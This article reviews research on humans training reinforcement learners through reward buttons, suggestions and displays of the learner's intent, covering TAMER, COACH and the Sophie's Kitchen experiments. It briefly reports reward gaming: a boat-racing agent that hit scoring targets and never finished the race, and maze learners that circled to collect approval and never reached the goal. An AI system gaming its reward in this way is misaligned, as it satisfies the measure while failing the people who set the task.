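# Human engagement and informative behaviour in interactive reinforcement learning: whether learners should show what they intend

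## How a person trains a reinforcement learner, and what the person can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person (the trainer) watches a program or robot (the learner) at work and trains it with approval and disapproval, suggestions or corrections. Much of the research concerns how the learner can make the best use of this input. A smaller group of researchers has asked whether people train better when the learner shows them its intentions, uncertainty or progress.

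### States, actions and rewards

For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is the information it has at a given moment: its position in the room, its battery charge and the dirt its sensors detect nearby. Its actions are the moves it can make, such as driving forward, turning left or returning to the dock. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The reward is a number it receives after each action, perhaps +1 for collecting a patch of dirt and −1 for a collision.

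A standard reinforcement learner looks beyond the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones marked down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and nothing when γ = 0.

Writing a good reward rule is hard. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a program that learned to drive a boat in a race. The highest-scoring policy it found was to hit special targets along the track, so it did that instead of finishing the race. The owner of a vacuum cleaner may also be unable to define "clean the room properly" in numbers, but can usually tell whether the machine is doing it. This is the reason for giving the owner two buttons in place of the programmed reward.

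### One cycle of TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduces TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a method built around those two buttons. The learner learns to predict how much reward the human trainer will give for action a in state s, a prediction written Ĥ(s,a). It receives no programmed reward.

1. The learner takes an action, and the trainer watches the result.
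2. The trainer presses a key worth +1 or −1, or presses nothing. Several presses in a row add up to a stronger judgement. Call the total h.
3. The learner assigns h to a recent action. In a slow task this is simply the last one; in a fast task the learner spreads h over the last few, to allow for human reaction time.
4. The learner computes the error, h − Ĥ(s,a), and moves its prediction a small fraction of the way towards h.
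5. The learner reads the new state, compares Ĥ for every action available there, and takes the action with the highest value.

If the trainer presses nothing, the learner skips the update. The lack of feedback could mean that the trainer looked away, or that they were satisfied with the result and left.

In an invented example, suppose the vacuum cleaner is at the edge of a rug with crumbs to its left. It predicts 0.5 for driving straight on and 0.2 for turning left, so it drives on, and the trainer presses −1. The error is −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for driving on falls to 0.35, still higher than 0.2, so the machine drives on again at the next visit. A second press lowers the prediction to 0.215 and a third to about 0.09, which is below 0.2, so the machine turns left on the fourth visit.

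The example also shows why TAMER can learn without trying actions at random. Disapproval lowers the learner's prediction for a bad action until another action has the highest prediction. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but warned that it fails where the trainer does not know of the better action. In practice, a learner usually computes Ĥ from features of the state and action rather than keeping a separate number for every situation, so one press also changes its predictions for similar situations.

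Learners trained this way improved quickly. Nine people trained learners to play Tetris, the falling-block game, and by the third game those learners cleared about 66 lines on average. The quickest comparable learner with a programmed reward had cleared 5 lines at that point and needed some 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually reached hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. In a second task, nineteen people taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. The learners with the five best trainers beat both self-taught programs, while those with the five worst did somewhat less well than the better-tuned one. Grouping trainers by their results exaggerates the difference between them, but the algorithm was the same for everyone and only the feedback differed.

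### Why TAMER ignores future reward

TAMER sets γ to 0, so the learner considers only the human reward for its immediate action. This would be a handicap with a programmed reward. In checkers, for instance, such a reward is typically zero until the game ends, and the learner has to work out which of its many moves brought the win. But a person watching the game disapproves of a poor move at once, because they foresee where it leads. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, used this example to argue that human reward already contains a judgement of long-term consequences. This leaves the learner with an ordinary prediction problem, in which each press labels recent behaviour.

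They offered this as a conjecture. Later experiments supported the design, partly for a different reason. People tend to press the positive key more often than the negative one, and *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) explains how this can mislead a far-sighted learner, which adds up future reward. If reaching the goal ends the episode, it also ends the approval, so the learner may do better by repeating a loop of moves that earn approval than by reaching the goal. In a small maze, 86.6% of trainers created such a "positive circuit" without meaning to, and performance collapsed as γ approached 1.

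The same article shows the limits of the short-sighted approach. The experimenters changed the task so that a learner that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept receiving rewards. In this version, a far-sighted variant called VI-TAMER learned well at γ = 0.99. It also learned something closer to the goal's location than to a fixed series of steps, which made it more robust when the maze changed. With γ at 0, the trainer can convey a policy but no general goal, and so has to micromanage, which gives the trainer more reason to want to know what the learner will do next.

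Later systems have kept TAMER's basic arrangement. *Deep TAMER* (2018) applied it to learners that work from raw images. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both methods as reward replacement, because they use predicted human reward in place of the task reward. Newer systems try to depend less on the trainer being always present and consistent. GUIDE learns a model of the trainer's feedback, which keeps supplying reward after the person stops. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE by converting the trainer's raw scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, because a trainer's standards drift over a session.

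### What the person supplies

A person can also teach a learner without pressing a button. The main types of teaching differ in what the person gives the learner and what the person must be able to do.

| Type | What the person supplies | With the vacuum cleaner | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward | A positive or negative judgement of what the learner did | Pressing −1 after it passes the crumbs | Telling good behaviour from bad |
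| Guidance | A suggestion about what to do next | Saying "turn left", or pointing at the crumbs | Knowing a good next step |
| Correction | An intervention that stops or redirects the learner | Taking hold of the machine and turning it | Spotting the error in time, and usually knowing a better course |
| Demonstration | An example of the task done properly | Steering it round the room by remote control | Being able to do the task |

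Human reward requires the least knowledge from the trainer. Knox and Stone point out that somebody who could never fly a helicopter can still say whether a flight went well, and a trainer often knows that something went wrong without knowing why. But each button press conveys little information. A reward of −1 rejects a move without indicating a better one. Guidance conveys more, but the learner has to be able to use it. If the trainer points at an object, for example, the learner needs some model of its surroundings to work out which actions lead there. Telling the learner which action to take is sometimes called informative advice, and here the information flows from person to learner.

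In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback by the person's intent. They count human reward as evaluation, and guidance, corrections and demonstrations mostly as instruction. They also include descriptive feedback, such as a rule never to cross a wet carpet. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot teaching, reports promising results from combining corrections with evaluations, partly because an expert can use a negative evaluation to discard examples that would spoil the training data.

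The trainer needs different information for each type of input. To reward an action, the trainer needs to have seen it. To give useful guidance, the trainer needs some idea of what the learner would otherwise do, or the suggestion may be redundant. To correct a mistake in time, the trainer needs to anticipate it.

### What the learner shows

In basic TAMER, the trainer sees only the state and the action. In the car task, a coloured bar on the car marked the direction of acceleration. The 2014 maze experiments used a simulated robot that left wheel tracks and pointed its eyes in the direction of its last move.

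In the rug example, the machine's prediction for driving on had dropped from 0.5 to 0.215 after two presses of −1, but the trainer had watched it drive on both times and could reasonably conclude that the button did not work. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. The robot's behaviour closes some of this gap. If a robot arm learning to assemble a chair offers two trajectories that carry the leg to different places, the teacher can infer that it is unsure where the leg goes. The review calls this implicit communication, and contrasts it with explicit signals, such as a screen that highlights the regions the robot has learned to reach.

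Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, provide a notation for this two-way arrangement. In the usual loop, the learner sends an action a to the environment, which returns a state s and a reward r. The person is outside this loop. A feedback interface turns their key presses into a numerical signal h for the learner, and a display gives them information. The display can include a⁺, extra information about the action, which may never reach the environment. When the vacuum cleaner turns left, the turn is a, and a⁺ could be an arrow on the owner's phone showing the turn or a figure for the machine's confidence in it. This extra information does no cleaning and can affect learning only by changing what the person does.

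Mathewson and Pilarski did not test whether such information helps, but their small study gives a reason to expect that a display which demands attention will reduce the feedback people give. Thirteen people trained a simulated robot while also controlling it through muscle signals from an armband, and they seemed to give less feedback when they had to do both.

In an online supplement to their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone wrote that feedback will be better if the learner can communicate "its action or its intent" than if the trainer sees only the state change, but they gave no measurements to support this. The supplement also told trainers not to reward an action they anticipated but had not yet seen, because TAMER applies all feedback to past actions.

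Informative behaviour is the general name for anything a learner does or displays to tell the trainer about its intentions, uncertainty, progress or knowledge. The vacuum cleaner could show:

- its next action, with an arrow before it turns, so that the owner can object before the mistake;
- its uncertainty, with a bar that rises in unfamiliar corners, so that the owner concentrates feedback there;
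- its past performance, with a chart of dirt collected on each run, so that the owner can tell whether the training is working;
- its goal, by setting off in a way that makes the destination obvious early;
- its learned knowledge, with a map of the places it has learned to clean or avoid, so that the owner can find the gaps;
- a written plan, such as "kitchen first, then the hall", which the owner can amend before the machine moves.

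Transparency is how well the trainer can tell the learner's internal state from what the learner shows. Showing more does not guarantee greater transparency. Metz and colleagues observe that an accurate account of a model's workings may be hard to follow, and that simplifying it makes it less accurate.

### Engagement, quality and performance

How would one know that a display had worked? One answer is that people train more. Li, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, define engagement by three measures: how long a person trains, how much feedback they give, and how often they give it. The three can come apart. Three hundred presses in ten minutes and three hundred spread over a week are the same amount at very different frequencies. Counting also takes some care, because a trainer who presses three times to stress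 one judgement has still judged only one action. (Metz and colleagues use "engagement" in another sense, for whether people volunteer feedback or give it on request.)

The quality of feedback is separate from its quantity. For TAMER, feedback is good if it leads the learner to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would want, with the best action first. A person can press the buttons many times and still give poor feedback, by pressing too late or approving of the wrong actions.

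The learner's performance is also separate, and needs an external measure such as lines cleared or dirt collected. The total human reward the learner receives can't serve as this measure, because the maze learner that circled for approval earned a lot of reward without ever reaching the goal. A display might raise engagement without changing quality, or might even lower quality. In Li and colleagues' Tetris experiment, the people who saw the learner's uncertainty gave the most feedback, but their learners cleared the fewest lines, though the difference in lines was not statistically significant.

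## Why a trainer's reward depends on what the learner seems about to do

When people training a robot are asked to judge what it does, they sometimes judge what they think it is going to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) explains this with an example similar to a parent shouting as a child walks towards a busy street. The child has done nothing wrong yet, but the parent can see where the child seems to be going.

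The argument for showing a learner's intentions assumes that the trainer watches the learner, predicts what it will do, and gives feedback on the predicted action. A wrong prediction therefore leads to wrong feedback. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner thinks it is heading for the dog's water bowl when it is about to turn away. They press −1 for a move the machine was never going to make. If they instead don't see where it is heading until it hits the bowl, the −1 is deserved but comes too late to prevent the spill. A machine that showed its next move might prevent both errors, provided that trainers do respond to what they expect and that the learning algorithm can use that feedback.

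### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) is an early study of how untrained people use reward. Eighteen people played a video game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and pick up, put down and use five objects. It had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states.

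Sophie used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. Players gave rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse, which turned a bar on the screen greener or redder. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The instructions described all of this as feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do. Clicking on an object did not affect Sophie's learning, but the experimenters included it to find out what people were trying to communicate.

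The instructions implied that an object reward should refer to the object Sophie had just used, but for eight players, fewer than half did. The experimenters then looked at object rewards given when Sophie was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray sat there empty. An empty bowl on the shelf is not progress towards baking a cake, so praise for it could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the eighteen players gave such rewards, which Thomaz and colleagues call anticipatory. In interviews, many players confirmed that they had meant the object Sophie should use next.

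Q-learning can only credit an anticipatory reward to the robot's last action, so a useful suggestion ends up reinforcing an unrelated action. The interface may have encouraged players to give these rewards, since clicking on an object is a lot like pointing at it and they had no other way to make a suggestion. (The follow-up study gave guidance its own mouse button and had Sophie look at objects before acting.) All but one of the players still taught the task successfully, and the study had no comparison group to show how much the misapplied rewards hindered them.

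Players also changed their training as they formed a theory of how Sophie learned. The ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the experimenters had expected feedback to fall as the novelty wore off. Players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many also tried object rewards and then dropped them because they seemed to do nothing, which was correct.

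About 70% of rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. They may have wanted to encourage the robot, or they may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie appeared to ignore them. Q-learning updates immediately after a negative reward, but the effect is visible only when the robot returns to the same state. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that learners should reveal more of their internal state.

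### Praise for doing better than usual

The players in the kitchen rewarded actions that had not happened yet. Expectations also affect how people judge an action they have just watched. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people online to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of its behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

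The dog behaved at its advertised level for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, whatever the trainer had done. Trainers responded to each step with a slider that ran from −50 to +50, and the experimenters compared their responses to the first step of that round:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | What the detour meant | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
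| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Decline | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers' feedback to the improving dog differed significantly from their feedback to the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So trainers praised or blamed a dog for the same step from the same square depending on how they thought it usually behaved. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback. TAMER instead assumes that feedback depends only on the state and the action.

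They propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its usual policy from state s onward, which is the average of Q(s,a) over all actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. An action has a positive advantage if Q(s,a) is greater than V(s), meaning the learner can expect a higher return from that action than from its usual behaviour.

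For the vacuum cleaner at the edge of the rug, with crumbs to its left, suppose that driving on is worth 0, a slow circle that catches some of the crumbs is worth 5, and turning left is worth 10. An untrained machine drives on nine times in ten and circles the rest of the time, so V is 0.5. Circling has an advantage of 4.5, and the owner praises it. After some training, the machine turns left nine times in ten and circles the rest of the time, so V is 9.5. Circling now has an advantage of −4.5, and the owner objects to a move they used to praise. Turning left has an advantage of 0.5, so praise for the best action fades as the machine chooses it more often. Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in both of these ways.

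MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on this idea and called it COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"). The learner's policy is a set of probabilities, π(a|s), which depend on adjustable parameters θ. When the trainer gives feedback f on action a, the parameters change by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is the step size and the gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make a more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Suppose a learner chooses equally between two actions, each with its own preference score, and converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax formula. With a step size of 0.5, one press of +1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to 62%, and one press of −1 lowers it to 38%.

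If f equals the advantage, these steps lead on average to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges.

Fading praise can make a TAMER learner abandon a correct action, because TAMER treats each press as a measurement of how much reward the action deserves. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid presses, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward. One press was so much less than the learner predicted that it lowered the prediction for staying below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise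 strengthens the action.

In simulations, the better method depended on the trainer. With a trainer that rewarded each correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. With a trainer that gave the advantage as feedback, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 attempts. On the real robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each and TAMER learned three of them, but the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used fading praise.

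The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. The detour was the "alright" dog's usual behaviour, so it had an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18 on average. They seem to have judged it partly against the shortest route. The simulated trainers also had information that people lack, because the program calculated the advantage from the learner's true policy. To do that, a person would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice, people have to estimate the policy by watching.

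Under COACH, a display can therefore help by showing the trainer how the learner usually behaves. The more accurately the trainer knows this, the closer their feedback can come to the true advantage. In the dog experiment, the experimenters supplied part of this knowledge themselves by telling people how good the dog was.

### Reward as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported experiments that help to show how well people can estimate a learner's policy just by watching, although they mainly studied what people mean by a reward. A biscuit given to a dog could be an incentive, which the dog will try to earn again, or a message that the dog did the right thing.

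The test was whether people give feedback that lets a learner keep earning reward by repeating a loop of moves, as in Knox and Stone's maze. A trainer who thinks of rewards as incentives would have to prevent such loops. Thirty-nine people gave feedback on single moves by 24 dogs, which were supposed to follow a garden path into a house, and 36 of the people left at least one profitable loop. Then 180 people trained learners that responded to their feedback. They succeeded in teaching the learners that treated reward as a message about the correct action. The learners that maximised reward tended to stay on the path and collect praise without going into the house, and the trainers did not reduce the praise to stop them.

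People also appear to think of punishment as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the point. A message can also refer to the future, which fits the praise for Sophie's empty bowl. Thomaz and colleagues, in *Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback*, argue that negative feedback concerns both what the learner did and what it should do next.

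However, people mean different things by their feedback. Among the 39 trainers, Ho and colleagues found one group of 15 who rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. An algorithm that treats every +1 as "correct action" would misinterpret the second group's rewards.

To find out what people infer from behaviour, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a fixed script in which it gradually improved, whatever feedback it received. After each day, the trainers rated the dog's ability, and from the second day they also rated its improvement. The average correlation between rated and true ability was 0.95, while the correlation for improvement was 0.44. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had earlier reported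 0.85 for improvement, but a longer version of the experiment with 41 new people gave 0.49, which supports the lower figure.

In the longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. People gradually reduced their praise for its correct steps, as COACH would predict. The advantage of an action that the learner always takes is zero, but on the day after this run people were still giving about 0.4 on a scale where 1 was the highest reward.

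People can judge how well a learner is doing from its behaviour alone, at least on a grid of nine squares where the right route takes four steps. They are much worse at judging their own influence. All 37 trainers of the scripted dog rated it as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, even though its behaviour was scripted. In a task this simple, trainers would probably gain little from a display of the learner's ability. It would be more useful to show them what their last press changed, which they can't see for themselves.

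### Which action gets the credit

A trainer's correct judgement can still do harm if the learner attaches it to the wrong action. Deciding which past action a delayed reward refers to is called credit assignment. TAMER spreads the reward from each button press over recent actions to allow for a human reaction time of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner takes three actions of half a second each. In action A it drives along the wall, from 0 to 0.5 seconds. In action B it turns towards some crumbs, from 0.5 to 1.0. In action C it drives into the water bowl, from 1.0 to 1.5. The owner presses −1 at 1.2 seconds. If every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, the press refers to something that happened between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds. This window is 0.6 seconds long, so the learner divides the credit as follows:

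- A occupies 0.1 seconds of the window and gets 0.1/0.6 = 1/6.
- B occupies 0.5 seconds of it and gets 0.5/0.6 = 5/6.
- C starts as the window closes and gets nothing.

This is sensible if the owner can react only to what the machine has done. But a screen could announce each action while the previous one is under way. An arrow for C would then appear at 0.5 seconds, pointing at the bowl, and the owner would respond by pressing −1 at 1.2 seconds, 0.7 seconds after it appeared. The learner would receive the same press at the same time as before, so it would make the same calculation and attribute the −1 to B.

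If the learner had predicted a reward of 0.5 for B, a label of −5/6 and a step size of 0.1 would lower the prediction to 0.37. After a few more presses like this, the machine may stop turning towards the crumbs, while its prediction for driving into the bowl stays the same. The owner understood the arrow and judged the plan correctly, but the label was wrong because the display prompted a kind of feedback that the algorithm could not handle.

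Knox and colleagues changed TAMER to accept feedback on actions the learner had announced but not yet taken. Their robot, Nexi, spoke the name of its next action while carrying out the current one. The trainer had two buttons for judging the current action and two more for judging the announced one. The learner kept a separate time window for announcements and divided credit within it by the same method. In the vacuum cleaner example, the announcement of B lasts from 0 to 0.5 seconds and the announcement of C from 0.5 to 1.0. Pressing the negative announcement button at 1.2 seconds therefore assigns 1/6 of the blame to the planned B and 5/6 to the planned C. Both pairs of buttons train the same model of the person's reward, so the vacuum cleaner can learn to avoid the bowl without hitting it first. Knox and colleagues built a prototype and planned to compare training with and without the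 extra buttons, but did not report results from that comparison.

An announcement also has to come early enough. In the example, the owner has half a second between the arrow and the start of C. If their response delays were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, they would press in time only half the time. A warning 0.8 seconds ahead would always be early enough. The wheeled robot trained with COACH chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, or about 24 times in 0.8 seconds, so a display for such a robot would have to show a longer stretch of intended movement than a single action.

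### Four effects to test for

A learner that shows what it intends to do could get better-timed feedback, if its algorithm can use responses to intentions. Trainers who know what the learner is about to do can object before a mistake or soon after it begins. An experimenter could measure the delay between the start of an action and the button press that refers to it, and count how many mistakes trainers prevent. Both measurements require separate buttons for plans and completed actions, or some other record of what each press meant, because with one pair of buttons an early response to the next action looks the same as a late response to the previous one.

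A display could also help trainers choose where to comment. They could leave the learner alone where it already does well and save their feedback for places where it is about to go wrong. This can be measured by the share of feedback that trainers give in states where the learner prefers a wrong action. That share could rise even if total feedback fell.

The learner's display might also help trainers judge its actions more accurately. An experimenter could test this by adapting the dog experiment to script the learner's behaviour, vary only the display, and compare people's feedback on identical actions. What counts as accurate depends on the algorithm. TAMER needs feedback that ranks the actions correctly, while COACH needs feedback close to the advantage. Trainers who are told that a learner usually does badly might praise a mediocre action, which would suit COACH but could cause TAMER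 to overrate that action.

Finally, a display might lead people to train for longer. Sophie's players gave more rewards once they believed their feedback was working, and a display could convince people of this sooner. Session length and the number of presses are easy to record, but extra presses won't help a learner that credits them to the wrong actions. Experimenters can check for this by comparing learners given the same number of presses, with and without the display.

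## Showing the next action before taking it

After finding that players used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next, Andrea Thomaz changed the kitchen game. She first gave players a separate way to make suggestions, then had Sophie look at the objects it was considering before it acted. Her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), reports tests of both changes on ordinary players. The gaze test addresses whether people teach differently when they can see what a learner might do.

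### How the modified learner works

With both changes in place, Sophie goes through the following steps for each action.

1. It compares its estimated values for the actions available and makes a shortlist, which contains the action with the highest value and any others within a small margin β of it.
2. It looks at the object of each shortlisted action for one second. An action without an object, such as turning to the left, gets no look and adds no time.
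3. The player can right-click on an object, which draws a yellow square around it. The instructions explain this as telling Sophie, "Pay attention to this!"
4. If the player has clicked on something, Sophie picks at random from the actions that involve that object. Otherwise it picks from the shortlist.
5. It acts, then waits briefly while the player gives a reward with the left mouse button.
6. It updates its estimate by the ordinary Q-learning rule, where s′ is the new state and a′ is any action available there:

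Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

The pause before an action therefore lasts one second for every shortlisted action that has an object. Sophie never has more than five choices in the web version of the game, so the pause can last up to five seconds.

In an invented example, Sophie is facing the shelf and values picking up the flour at 0.42, the eggs at 0.40, the tray at 0.38 and the spoon at 0.10. With β = 0.05, the shortlist is flour, eggs and tray, and Sophie spends three seconds looking at them. The player clicks on the eggs, Sophie picks them up, and the player gives a reward of +1. If α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the best action in the new state is worth 0.5, the value of picking up the eggs rises by 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 − 0.40), to 0.505. The next time Sophie is in this state, the eggs lead the flour by more than β, so Sophie looks only at the eggs and acts after one second. The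 game speeds up as Sophie learns, which gives the player a rough idea of how much Sophie has learned.

In this design, a suggestion changes only which action Sophie tries. Sophie has to learn from the reward afterwards whether the action was good.

MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, recommends gaze as a way "to indicate future intended actions". Sophie's gaze in the game is less specific. Sophie looks at the options it is considering before it chooses one, so the player can tell what it will do next only when there is a single option. A look at the bowl also doesn't show whether Sophie would pick it up or put something in it.

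### How much suggestions help

Gaze could only be useful in this game if suggestions were useful, so Thomaz tested those first, in a version where Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action and did not look at anything. She compared players who could give both rewards and suggestions with players who could give only rewards. The average results were:

| To learn the task | Rewards only | Rewards and suggestions | Reduction |
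|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Failures before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 41% |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Sophie also spent more time in useful states, 72% compared with 60%. Thomaz counted a state as useful if it lay on a loop-free route to the finished cake that was at most a quarter longer than the shortest route.

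Learning took fewer actions mainly because it took fewer attempts, since the average attempt was only slightly shorter (about 25 actions, down from 29). About half of the drop in attempts came from fewer failures. The other half came from attempts that did not end in failure, which fell from about ten to three. So suggestions seem to have helped Sophie both find a correct sequence and repeat it reliably.

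Thomaz also trained 20 Sophies herself on a simplified task, ten with suggestions and ten without, to see what an expert could achieve. She rewarded or punished every action and, in the sessions with suggestions, pointed out the right object at every opportunity. With suggestions, the number of actions fell by 39%, from 151.5 to 92.6. MacQuarrie (2012) gives the same 39% when summarising the 2008 journal article on these experiments, but doesn't separate the expert from the ordinary players. The thesis figure for ordinary players is 55%, which is the better guide to what an untrained person can gain from making suggestions.

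Judging by the statistical tests, this comparison involved 28 players. Thomaz recruited additional people for the version with suggestions and compared their game logs with those of a rewards-only group. If the two groups played at different times, other differences between them may have contributed to the result. Still, the effect is large and has a simple explanation. Without suggestions, Q-learning has to find the right sequence by chance, while a person who knows how to bake a cake can use suggestions to steer it away from states that don't lead to the goal.

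### What changed when Sophie looked first

For the gaze experiment, Thomaz put the game on the web and collected data from more than 75 people. Two groups could give rewards and suggestions. In one group, Sophie waited for a fixed time before each action. In the other, Sophie looked at the objects on its shortlist. The degrees of freedom in the tests suggest that the comparison between these groups covered 53 players.

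Thomaz predicted that gaze would improve the timing of suggestions. For each player, she calculated the share of suggestions that came when Sophie was uncertain, with three or more actions on its shortlist, and the share that came when it was fairly certain, with three or fewer. The first share was 48% with gaze and 36% without, and the second was 79% with gaze and 85% without.

These percentages add up to more than 100 because a shortlist of exactly three counts as both certain and uncertain. Subtracting the overlap gives a clearer picture:

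| Actions on the shortlist | Share of suggestions without gaze | Share with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Players who saw Sophie's gaze gave a larger share of their suggestions when Sophie had many options, but just over half still came when Sophie had only one or two.

The statistical evidence is modest. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and obtained p = 0.015 for the fall and p = 0.027 for the rise. Testing for a change in either direction would double these values, putting the rise at 0.054, just above the usual 5% threshold. The two results are also far from independent, because a player who gives a larger share of suggestions at one end must give a smaller share at the other.

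Shares of suggestions cannot establish Thomaz's conclusion that people "give more guidance when it is needed and less when it is not". Suppose one player makes 64 suggestions when the shortlist is short and 36 when it is long, while another makes 64 and 59. The second player's shares are 52% and 48%, which match the gaze group, yet this player made no fewer suggestions than the first in either case. The thesis does not give the total number of suggestions for either group.

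The paper also doesn't report how many times Sophie was in each situation. Shortlists are often long early in training, when many actions still have similar values. If the slower game led some people in the gaze group to stop sooner, early training would make up more of their sessions, and the shares would shift even if nobody changed how they taught.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of need. If Sophie has five candidates and only one is right, a suggestion raises its chance of choosing the right object from one in five to certainty. If its only candidate is already right, a suggestion adds nothing. Both cases support Thomaz's measure. But Sophie's only candidate can also be wrong, perhaps because a player rewarded the wrong action by mistake, and then a suggestion is very useful. Sophie can also have both the flour and the eggs as candidates when either would do, and then it doesn't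 need a suggestion. An experimenter could deal with this by counting how often a suggestion replaced an action that would have led away from the goal.

The analysis of the gaze experiment contains no comparison of attempts, actions or failures like the one in the suggestions experiment, so it does not show whether gaze affected how quickly Sophie learned. The thesis abstract states that transparency affects a person's instruction and that this "in turn positively impacts the learning process", but in the kitchen game Thomaz measured only the effect on instruction.

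### Information or extra time?

Gaze showed players which objects Sophie was considering and roughly how uncertain it was, but it also changed how long they had to respond. The change in timing alone might explain the result.

The pause before each action was fixed for players without gaze, but for the gaze group it grew with the length of the shortlist. If the fixed pause was 1.5 seconds, as in the suggestions experiment, the gaze group had twice as long to respond when Sophie was considering three objects, more than three times as long when it was considering five, and half a second less when it was considering only one. If Sophie's only candidate was to turn, there was no pause. The gaze group would therefore have had more chances to make suggestions when Sophie was uncertain, and fewer when it was certain, even if they ignored its gaze.

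A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that the chance of a suggestion is proportional to the length of the pause, that every shortlisted action has an object, and that both groups met each kind of situation equally often. If shortlists of one and two actions are equally common, their pauses average 1.5 seconds, the same as the fixed pause. The pause is twice as long for shortlists of three and about three times as long for those of four or five. Multiplying the shares without gaze (64%, 21% and 15%) by these ratios gives 64, 42 and 45, or 42%, 28% and 30% of the total. Shortlists of three or more actions would then account for 58% of suggestions, compared with the 48% observed.

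People probably don't make twice as many suggestions when they have twice as long, so this exaggerates the effect of time, but a weaker effect would still be enough. More time might have led the players without gaze to make more suggestions, even if they already had "ample opportunity" to do so, as Thomaz notes. A player has to work out what Sophie should do, find the object and move the mouse to it, which takes longer than pressing a button to approve.

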